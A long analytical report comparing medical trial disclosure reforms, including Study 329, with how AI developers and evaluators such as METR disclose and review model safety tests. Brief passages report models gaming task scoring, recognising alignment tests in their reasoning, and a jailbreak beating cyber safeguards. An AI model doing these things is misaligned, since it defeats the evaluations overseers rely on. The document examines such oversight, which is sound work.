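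The hardest declaration would cover tests that the developer left out. The developer could state, for example, that it ran 40 safety evaluations, reported 31 and left out nine, with a reason for each omission. This declaration could be more useful than all the others combined, given how much leaving trials unpublished inflated results in psychiatry. It is also the easiest to fake, because outsiders have no second record to check it against, whereas the Sunshine Act gives them one for payments.

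### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

Researchers have already designed formats for some of these declarations. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a checklist that developers or outside testers could attach to a system card. It asks about six things:

- who the evaluators were, including their expertise and background
- what they tested, and when the result would go out of date
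- how they tested it, and how to interpret the scores
- what access to the model they had, and how much time, money and computing power
- how the organisation chose and paid them, which the checklist calls integrity
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors

Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025, against this checklist. A report got 0 for no information on an item, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity. Only three reports had any information about how evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those mostly described people recruited to provide a human score for comparison, rather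 than the main testing team. None of the 20 reports specified when its results would expire. The reports from two outside testers, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, all scored zero on integrity.

These scores measure what a report discloses, not how good its tests were, and they predate the long reports of 2026. But the pattern matches medicine, where papers described their methods in detail while disclosing little about who controlled the work. Official guidance has done little to correct this imbalance. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for information on integrity and two for information on access.

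The checklist takes time to complete, and Staufer and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers. There is little sign that developers have adopted it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other reporting formats and remarks that most such formats "remain proposals on paper".

Evaluation Cards are designed to avoid that fate by not relying on developers to fill in a form. The tool collects published results from leaderboards, test software and volunteers, matches those that refer to the same model and benchmark, and shows readers what is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary, which explains, for example, that nobody has documented how a model was prompted during testing.

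Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the tool had results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. The tool may have missed settings that a developer published in a footnote or a separate document, so the true gap could be smaller. The developers' weaker documentation is still surprising, because they have the most information about their own runs.

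The tool also shows why a second source matters. For 98.2% of the combinations, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of 181 groups of results that came from more than one organisation and used the same measure, the results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Some of those differences probably come from different settings, but nobody can check this without knowing the settings.

Unlike most proposals, Evaluation Cards already work, but there is little evidence so far that they help anyone. That evidence comes from interviews during development, in which one participant called the time saved "huge". Reuel and colleagues have not yet studied users systematically, and no evidence shows that a developer has disclosed more because of the tool. The tool deals mainly with benchmark scores. Readers can use it to find out who reported a score, but not who drafted the paragraph interpreting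 it or which results the developer never published.

### Whether disclosure punishes candid developers

The most open developers may also draw the most criticism for their declarations, because filling in every line of an Audit Card gives critics more to quote. Kesselheim's experiment suggests this worry is reasonable, since a company could have made a better impression on those doctors by leaving out the funding line.

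In John and colleagues' trial in medicine, however, declared conflicts did not lower the scores that reviewers gave to papers. Loewenstein and colleagues note that people sometimes trust an adviser more after a disclosure, because they take it as a sign of honesty. That trust would protect candid developers, but it would also reward a developer that disclosed a conflict and then exaggerated. The reaction seems to depend on the reader, and journalists may well be harsher than journal reviewers.

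One reply is to count silence against a developer, as the Audit Cards scoring does. A report that says nobody reviewed its tests, and explains why, gets full marks for disclosing its review process, while a report that doesn't mention review gets zero. Readers can then criticise the lack of review without making the admission look worse than silence. But a developer that publishes no report gets no score, so anyone who ranks developers this way should include those that publish nothing and put them at the bottom.

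Another reply is to require the same declarations from everyone. Drug companies all have to report their payments on a federal website and can be fined for omissions, so a company can't gain an advantage by withholding its own. California's law already does something similar for summaries of risk assessments, but declarations about who drafted a section or what a model wrote remain voluntary, so developers that make them take a risk their rivals can avoid.

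Evaluation Cards are gentler because they show gaps without giving grades or pass marks. A blank field worries a developer less than a bad grade would, but it also gives them less reason to fill it in. The tool has a field for a link to a test plan published in advance, which so far is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

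## Requiring independent authors, analysts and open data in medicine

Disclosure tells readers about a sponsor's control but doesn't reduce it. Medicine has also tried to remove some of that control. Journal editors defined how much work a person must do to be named as an author, *JAMA* required companies to have an outside statistician analyse their trials, and researchers pressed companies and regulators to release the files behind the papers.

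### How a guest author can meet the criteria

Professor Lind failed ICMJE's first condition for authorship because he had no part in the trial. The company could have fixed that with one meeting, where Ruth, its statistician, presented her tables and Lind said what he thought they meant. He would then have helped to interpret the data, though someone would have to decide whether his help was "substantial". He could meet the second condition by reviewing Tom's manuscript critically instead of drafting it, and a page of comments would be enough. He could meet the third by approving the final version by email. For the fourth, he would have to agree to be accountable for the work, which he could do without looking at the patient data.

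None of the conditions requires an author to have chosen the trial's question, held its data or written the first draft. An editor who suspects a guest author has little evidence beyond the authors' own account. Wager thought editors would often struggle to notice that an author was missing. She also cited a survey in which 62% of 66 British academics disagreed with at least one part of the criteria.

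In a joint statement in 2001, ICMJE's editors wanted authors to have access to the trial's data and to control the decision to publish, because some contracts let the sponsor veto a paper. In a 2009 debate published by Gøtzsche and colleagues, Kassirer wrote that journals increasingly refused papers unless the researchers controlled that decision. Some journals also wanted authors to have had full control of the data, or to have run the statistical tests and made the tables themselves.

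A company can meet the weaker versions of these demands almost as easily. Giving Lind a password counts as giving him access to the data, even if he never uses it. Control over the decision to publish is worth little to him if the company wrote the only manuscript. Three years after the editors' statement, the Danish protocols still restricted doctors' right to publish.

Cancer research shows why academics accept such terms. *Conflict of interest in academic oncology* reports that industry supported 78% of randomised cancer trials between 2005 and 2009, and that academic oncologists' reputations depend partly on leading trials. It also describes companies that decide the protocol's exact wording, or have a large say in it, and whose writers sometimes give the lead investigator a first draft and the key conclusions. An investigator who edits and approves that draft can honestly meet all four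 ICMJE conditions.

A stricter approach is to list what each person did. Drummond Rennie and others proposed this in 1997 and the ICMJE endorsed it, but Wager found ten years later that few journals outside the largest general ones had adopted it. If nobody on the list analysed the data, an editor can ask who did. Gøtzsche wanted editors always to ask who wrote the protocol and the first draft and who did the statistics, and to contact any of them who were not authors. He also wanted authors to keep their drafts in case of an investigation, and ethics committees to reject protocols without named authors.

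The medical writers in the debate suggested a milder version, a checklist on which authors confirm that they controlled the paper's main points. The *Clinical Journal of Oncology Nursing* went much further in 2005 and rejected manuscripts that medical writers or communication companies had written, but few editors did the same.

These measures would make a false byline harder to arrange, but a company could comply with them and still publish the same conclusion.

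### JAMA's outside statisticians

From July 2005, *JAMA* required company-sponsored trials to have an independent analysis by a statistician at an academic institution. In the invented blood pressure trial, a statistician from outside the company would have had to analyse Ruth's data before the journal would publish the paper. Some statisticians criticised the rule, and there were rumours that drug companies would boycott the journal.

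*JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) counted the randomised trials with any company support that *JAMA* published in the three years before the rule and the three years after. For comparison, it also counted those in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *The Lancet*, which had no such rule. Trials were included even if the company only supplied drugs or equipment. The percentages below are these trials' share of all randomised trials in each journal.

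| Journal | Company-supported trials before July 2005 | Company-supported trials after |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 107 (60%) | 63 (47%) |
| *NEJM* | 155 (60%) | 196 (71%) |
| *The Lancet* | 106 (53%) | 129 (61%) |

*JAMA* published 71 randomised trials without company support before the rule and 70 after it, so almost the whole decline was in company-supported trials. Across the three journals, company-supported trials rose slightly, from 368 to 388. Wager and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that companies want to publish in only a few leading journals, so a strict rule at one of them sends papers to the others. If so, the rule would have done little for the medical literature as a whole.

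Their data can't prove this. They saw only published trials, and *JAMA* told them it had no acceptance rates by source of funding, so they couldn't tell whether companies sent fewer papers or the editors rejected more. Submissions of all kinds fell from 5,744 in 2005 to 5,354 in 2006 and then partly recovered, which fits a boycott but is weak evidence for one.

Oddly, the largest falls were also in kinds of trial that the rule should hardly have affected. Trials that companies paid for entirely fell only from 49 to 39, but jointly funded trials fell from 23 to 5, and trials for which companies supplied only free drugs or equipment fell from 35 to 19. Academic statisticians usually analyse the last two kinds anyway. Perhaps the rule put off researchers who could easily have complied, or perhaps something else changed at *JAMA* in the same years.

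*JAMA* dropped the requirement in 2013. According to *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*, the journal had found no significant changes in the studies' results. The journal now asks at least one author who is independent of any commercial funder to confirm that they had access to the data and to take responsibility for the accuracy of the analysis. This is much closer to the 2001 statement, and Lind could sign it.

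*JAMA*'s finding may mean that company statisticians do their calculations correctly, but there are other possible explanations. The outside check may have deterred misreporting, since Pyke and colleagues had argued in 2010 that such a check gives companies a strong incentive to be honest. Companies with doubtful analyses could also have gone to another journal, leaving *JAMA* with the papers least likely to change. And a statistician who repeats the company's analysis on the company's data should get the same answer even if the company chose the wrong analysis, which is roughly what happened in the best-documented case of a misreported trial.

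### Study 329

In 1994, the drug company SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began testing its antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) on adolescents with major depression. The trial, known as Study 329, enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 at 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada. For eight weeks, each took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo.

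The protocol named two primary outcomes. One was the change in a patient's score on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression severity. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. The company's planners considered a 4-point advantage over placebo large enough to matter to patients.

Paroxetine did not beat placebo by a statistically significant margin on either outcome. Healy, the psychiatrist who had refused to sign another company's review, describes an internal document in which the company acknowledged that neither this trial nor a second one had shown that the drug worked in minors. The company planned to publish the good parts of Study 329 for commercial reasons. Healy is a harsh critic of the company and later helped to reanalyse the trial.

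The company hired Scientific Therapeutics Information to produce the paper. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* recounts that the firm's writer worked from a summary of the company's final report, produced every draft and revised the text with limited input from the named authors. The paper thanked her for "editorial assistance", a phrase Gøtzsche singled out in 2009 as a euphemism for writing the paper.

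The paper appeared in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* in July 2001. It had 22 authors, led by Martin Keller of Brown University, and called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) cites a 2008 article by the Australian researcher Jon Jureidini arguing that at least ten of the 22 made no substantial contribution. The authors have denied that anyone ghostwrote the paper. The company sent copies to doctors prescribing the drug to adolescents, although the regulator had never approved that use.

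#### The reanalysis

In 2013, an international group of researchers asked companies to publish their abandoned trials and correct their misreported ones. If a company did not, outsiders would do it using the trial's documents. GSK announced no plan to correct Study 329, and maintained that the paper reflected its authors' honest views. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) therefore reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329*, following the original protocol. They used the clinical study report from GSK's website. After long negotiations, GSK also let them see about 77,000 pages of case report forms, on which doctors had recorded what happened to each patient.

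The new analysis found that depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was 1.6 points, less than half of what the planners had considered meaningful. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (P = 0.20). About 67% of patients responded to paroxetine and 55% to placebo, but chance could explain that gap too. Neither drug beat placebo by a statistically significant margin on any secondary outcome in the protocol.

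These figures matched those in the company's own clinical study report, so the company had calculated them correctly. The 2001 paper looked positive because it reported four measures that the protocol did not mention, and only those four had statistically significant results. According to the clinical study report, the four measures came from an analysis plan that the company made about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues asked GSK for that plan several times and never received it.

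An outside statistician working under *JAMA*'s rule would have found the problem only by checking those four measures against the protocol.

The reanalysis changed the picture of the drug's harms more than that of its benefits:

| | 2001 paper | Company's study report | 2015 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events on paroxetine (93 patients) | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| Adverse events on placebo (87 patients) | 207 | 277 | 330 |
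| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour on paroxetine | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour on placebo | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The company could get the lower figures through the way side effects were coded and reported, without inventing data. Its coding system labelled most suicidal behaviour "emotional lability", which sounds like moodiness. The paper also left out side effects that occurred in fewer than 5% of patients, and a common problem can fall below that limit if staff record it under several names, such as when agitation is recorded as anxiety in one patient and nervousness in another.

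The paper also put psychiatric side effects in the same category as headaches and dizziness. Because headaches and dizziness were common in every group, this made the drug and the placebo look more alike. Le Noury and colleagues separated them and found 103 psychiatric events on paroxetine and 24 on placebo. They also counted events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug.

The doctors' judgements introduced another distortion. According to the 2001 paper, 11 patients on paroxetine and two on placebo had serious adverse events, but the doctors treating them attributed only one of the 11 to the drug. Another doctor knew that a patient was taking a placebo but still attributed the patient's suicidal thoughts to the trial medication, on the grounds that the placebo had not helped.

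The new figures on harm warrant caution. Few patients were suicidal, Le Noury and colleagues ran no statistical tests on those numbers, and they acknowledged that other researchers might classify some cases differently. The team was not neutral, either. One member, Healy, had been an expert witness against GSK in cases about paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another, Jureidini, to analyse the company's documents. To limit bias, the team classified the side effects without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and published their data so that others could disagree.

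Their finding on benefit is much harder to dispute, because it rests on the company's own protocol and agrees with the company's own numbers.

#### What happened to the paper

The reanalysis came too late to change much for patients. Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* predicted little effect on prescribing, because the FDA had first warned about the drug's risks for young people more than a decade earlier. New York's attorney general had sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004. In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including that it had unlawfully promoted the drug for adolescents and helped prepare and publish a misleading article.

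The journal did not mark the article until 30 September 2025, when it attached an expression of concern. Three weeks earlier, a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, had sued the journal's owner and publisher to force a retraction. The notice refers to "concerns that have been raised" without listing them, and Peter Doshi, a senior editor at *The BMJ*, criticised it as "devoid of detail". By then, other papers had cited the article 451 times.

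A judge dismissed the lawsuit on 24 March 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026), he ruled that Murgatroyd had failed to show that a journal article was a consumer good or service under the local law. Murgatroyd may file again with a different argument. When the report came out in April, the journal was still reviewing the article and had not retracted it.

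Researchers who pool many trials must still decide how to handle such papers. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much older trials with serious data problems affect the overall estimates.

### Europe's published study reports

The team that reanalysed Study 329 depended on GSK's cooperation. For many newer drugs, researchers can get the study reports from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which has published them since October 2016. Its policy covers drugs that go through the EU's central approval procedure, whether or not they are approved. As EMA's *Clinical data publication* explains, each package contains the company's overview and summary of the evidence, the clinical study reports, and three appendices: the protocol, a blank case report form and the statistical methods.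 Anyone who registers can read the packages.

The company proposes what to black out. It must hide details that could identify patients, and it may ask to hide commercially confidential information if it can justify each redaction. EMA generally doesn't consider clinical data confidential. The agency reviews the proposal and recommends changes, and the company revises the documents before EMA publishes them. This review gives readers some protection that they don't have when a company redacts and publishes its own report.

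Other demands on EMA have interrupted publication. The agency published files on 50 medicines in the policy's first year, but suspended the work in 2018, according to Citeline's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies*. During the pandemic, it published data only on COVID-19 products. In September 2023, it resumed publication for drugs with new active ingredients.

*Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024) set out EMA's plan for the next stage, starting in the second quarter of 2025. It would cover all new applications and major extensions of a drug's use, but not generics or close copies of biological drugs. EMA would publish files from the backlog only on request. It has since completed that expansion, and its *Key figures in 2025* reports that the agency published 5,370 documents from 92 procedures that year, about as many as in 2024.

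If Study 329 had been in one of these packages, a reader could have compared the protocol with the results and seen that paroxetine failed on both primary outcomes. The suicidal behaviour would have been harder to find. Le Noury and colleagues reclassified the side effects using an appendix to the study report that listed the doctors' original descriptions for each patient. EMA's three appendices don't include such a list, so a reader would have had to rely more on the company's labels, such as "emotional lability".

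Even that list was incomplete. The team checked the case report forms of 31 paroxetine patients and found 159 adverse events, but the list had only 136 for the same patients. Le Noury and colleagues concluded that the study report was enough to reanalyse the benefits, but that analysing harms properly requires the patients' individual records. Under its policy, EMA expects to publish patient-level data as well, as Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* points out, but it does not currently do so.

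Checking patient records also takes so much time that few researchers will do it for a trial that nobody already suspects. GSK let the team view the forms only through a remote connection, one page at a time, without printing. Checking the forms for a third of the patients took about a thousand hours, and at least a thousand pages were missing from them. Over two years, the team exchanged more than 250,000 words of email.

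### Which remedies changed the conclusions

Of these remedies, only access to data has clearly overturned a published conclusion. Study 329 by itself does not show how often this would happen, because the researchers chose a trial they already thought was misreported. But Turner and colleagues' much broader study of antidepressants also depended on the regulator's files.

The authorship criteria mostly affect bylines. A stricter journal might have listed the writer of the Study 329 paper as an author and removed ten others, but doctors would still have read that the drug was effective. *JAMA*'s rule could in principle have changed papers' conclusions, but its measured effect was on where companies published. The rule might have had more effect if the other leading journals had adopted it and the statisticians had checked each paper against its protocol.

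Naming the staff who test AI models would likewise tell readers whom to ask, but it wouldn't change what the developer decides to publish. An outside analyst could do more if she had the original test plan and the model's full answers. Suppose Maya's team tests whether a model can help with a biological weapon, and the developer changes the scoring rule after seeing the answers. An analyst who receives only the final scores and the new rule will confirm the result. With the original plan and the full answers, she could see that the old rule would have put the model over the threshold.

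If those answers are too dangerous to publish, developers could let a few outsiders read them under supervision, as GSK did with its patient records. Reviewers need to be able to search the answers, annotate them and compare several at once, or the work could be as slow as it was for Le Noury and colleagues, who spent a thousand hours on the GSK records.

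## How outside reviewers check AI companies' reports

A few outsiders from government institutes, nonprofits and consulting firms already get supervised access to AI companies' files, largely on terms the companies set. Readers need to know those terms, because a favourable review means less if the reviewer was not free to publish an unfavourable one.

### Three ways to involve an outsider

Suppose Nadia works for an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A developer could let her test its new model and then report her result in the system card. Maya's colleagues at the developer would write the paragraph about her result and decide where to put it. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 presented the UK AI Security Institute's finding this way.

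The company could instead ask Nadia to review its risk report. She would write the review herself, but her topic would be the company's argument, and she would see only the unpublished evidence the company shared. Or the company could let her investigate a question inside the company and write her own report.

| | Testing a model | Reviewing the developer's report | Investigating inside the company |
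|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | Nadia or the developer | The developer, because its report sets the topic | Nadia, but the developer can refuse requests |
| What does she see? | The model's answers, sometimes its reasoning | The report and any internal material the developer shares | Internal data and interviews with staff |
| Who pays? | Varies; METR takes no fee but accepts free use of models | The same | The same |
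| Who controls publication? | The developer writes the card; Nadia may publish separately if her terms allow it | Nadia writes the review; the developer may have a redaction right or a veto right | Nadia writes the report; the developer can usually redact it |

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked under all three arrangements and often discloses its terms, so its work is the easiest to follow. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

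### Tests that the developer reports

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says outside testers should state which claim a test is meant to support, and should give evidence that the result is valid. Several of its examples show how much a result depends on the access a tester gets.

A reviewer's access includes how much computing they can use, which companies measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the allowance in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest allowance. A tester limited to 10 million tokens would have reported weaker performance, which would have made the model look safer.

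Testers also need to see how a model reached its answers. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, set up a test in which GPT-5.5 understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate thinking, showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of the control samples. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, people who reviewed the runs found that the model had sometimes exploited flaws in the tasks or scoring. Discounting the runs where it did so cut METR's estimate of the length of task the model can complete, measured in human working time, from about 13 hours to about 6.

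OpenAI has given METR and Apollo reasoning traces since GPT-5. Outside tests can reflect badly on a developer even when it supplies the questions. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards on malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had provided and found a single attack method that worked across them.

However, the playbook has no rule on who pays testers, or on whether OpenAI may redact or veto what they write. It recommends detailed reports "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" but doesn't specify who decides what counts as a concern, so a tester could follow every recommendation and still be unable to publish the result.

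OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before METR published it in August 2025, and summarised the evaluation in its own system card. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in a reply to a comment on the forum LessWrong: details and wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that OpenAI had received on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of these redactions had affected METR's conclusions. A list like this takes little effort to provide and helps readers judge how much they are missing. It belongs in the report, where more people will see it than in a comment thread.

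### Reviews of Anthropic's arguments

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports with a pilot in 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts so the reviewers could compare them. METR warned at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. It relied on Anthropic to provide honest and reasonably complete material.

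In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The first covered the 11 February text, and the second covered a revision that METR received on 3 March. An appendix listed the differences between the reviews. METR also received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

Publishing both reviews is better than what most journals do. A journal's readers usually see only the corrected paper, so they can't tell how good the first version was or what the reviewers had to fix. METR followed the same procedure for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and recommended that readers use the original review, which covered the report as METR had received it.

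That review, which METR published in May, was also its clearest criticism. Anthropic had argued in its report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, but METR did not think the report adequately supported this. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing needed changing, and it had found in earlier research that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

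METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. Someone who read only that METR had endorsed the "very low" rating would not have known that the report failed to justify it.

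METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also shows a limit of counting redactions, since a report without any can still depend on material that readers can't see. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any particular redaction in this section, but the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

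### From a veto right to a redaction right

On 20 October 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't.

That counts in Anthropic's favour, but when a developer holds a veto, readers can't tell from the published reviews alone whether others were blocked. Suppose a developer arranges ten reviews over several years, keeps a veto over each, and blocks the two harshest. The public would see eight unredacted reviews and might conclude that the developer welcomed criticism. Outsiders wouldn't know about the other two unless the reviewers were free to reveal that they existed. Doctors had the same problem with the 23 antidepressant trials that never reached a journal. A veto may also influence the reviews that do appear, because reviewers who want to publish have a reason to soften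 their wording. There is no evidence that either happened here.

METR worked under different terms for the two reports it published on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was METR's own investigation, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from either one. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

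These terms are clearly better for readers than a veto, because readers can learn that Anthropic removed something and that it mattered, even though they can't learn what it was. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk, so Anthropic could not use redactions to hide an unfavourable verdict.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The November investigation let METR compare Anthropic's public account with its private one. In its August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), a financial news story published the same day as the report, repeated this claim.

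*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

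The public wording was defensible, because the estimate of 1.97 is below 2 and Anthropic had said that it expected the true figure to be lower. But someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not guess that the company thought it might already have passed 2. When Claude reviewed the August draft, it had found a similar gap between the wording and the record in another section.

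Commercial secrecy does not explain the difference very well, because "roughly two" would have revealed no more to a competitor about Anthropic's methods than the published phrase did. The difference looks more like the choice of wording that Tom makes when he drafts a conclusion from finished tables. An outsider could notice it only by reading both versions.

In its review of the section, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but added that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The low-risk finding supports the August report. The threshold finding concerns a borderline case, in which it matters whether a company writes "roughly" or "not yet".

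### What readers lost to the redactions

METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It also saw scores for unreleased models, but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected, but that Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

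Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This differs slightly from the figure in the August report, in which Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. METR estimated the whole change in pace, whatever its cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. The finding covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

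Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redacted items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The published evidence included informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their work. The average answer was about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

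The benchmark analysis remained public, but it can't establish how much progress has sped up. In METR's main version, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean little has changed, while 2.9 would mean Anthropic now makes a year's worth of its earlier progress in about four months. METR settled on a figure near 2 partly because of evidence it could not publish, so readers can't check why METR considers 2 more likely than 1.2.

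The redactions were a bigger problem because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A competent summary would have lost little if all the evidence had pointed in one direction. When people who have seen the data disagree about what it means, other experts could help most by looking at it themselves.

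Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details. This is a serious argument, since publishing details of how AI speeds up research could intensify a race that Anthropic itself considers dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and nobody outside the company could overrule a redaction that served only that purpose. In Europe, a drug company that wants to black out part of a study report has to justify it to the EMA.

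Developers sometimes remove less than this when they control which non-public evidence is published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public one, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which collects METR's posts about the project. METR was able to state that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

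### Whether METR is independent

AP (2026) described METR as an independent monitoring group when it reported the November findings. Some critics dispute that description. The dispute matters more when readers can't see the evidence and have to rely on the reviewer's judgement.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the power to have certain sensitive findings redacted. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to have relevant expertise, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

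Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered the title's question with "No". Gyges objects mainly to personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

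Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving funded that programme. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits this is impossible to prove.

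The complaint about the RAND grant seems the weaker one, since it is hard to see how Anthropic could use the grant to punish METR for a harsh review. The free tokens are a more direct benefit. Nadia can't test a model without using it, so free access for testing is no more suspicious than a drug company supplying the pills for a trial. But METR also uses the companies' tokens for its own research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for. In the November investigation, METR used the tokens mostly for data analysis. It could reduce the suspicion by publishing how many tokens each company gave it, what they would have cost, and what share it used for testing.

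METR also disclosed a conflict of interest that outsiders would not have discovered. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. In 2025, Staufer and colleagues gave METR's reports zero for information about conflicts and contracts, so this disclosure is a considerable improvement. Disclosure does not remove the conflict, but a colleague without it reviewed this person's work, which is at least a practical safeguard.

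METR's publications do not read like favours to friends. It criticised the February report's reasoning, thought the August wording was too uninformative, and announced that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence in November. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in both reviews of the sections on automated research, and those ratings may have been right. METR's independence will face a harder test when it thinks a model is dangerous and Anthropic wants to release it.

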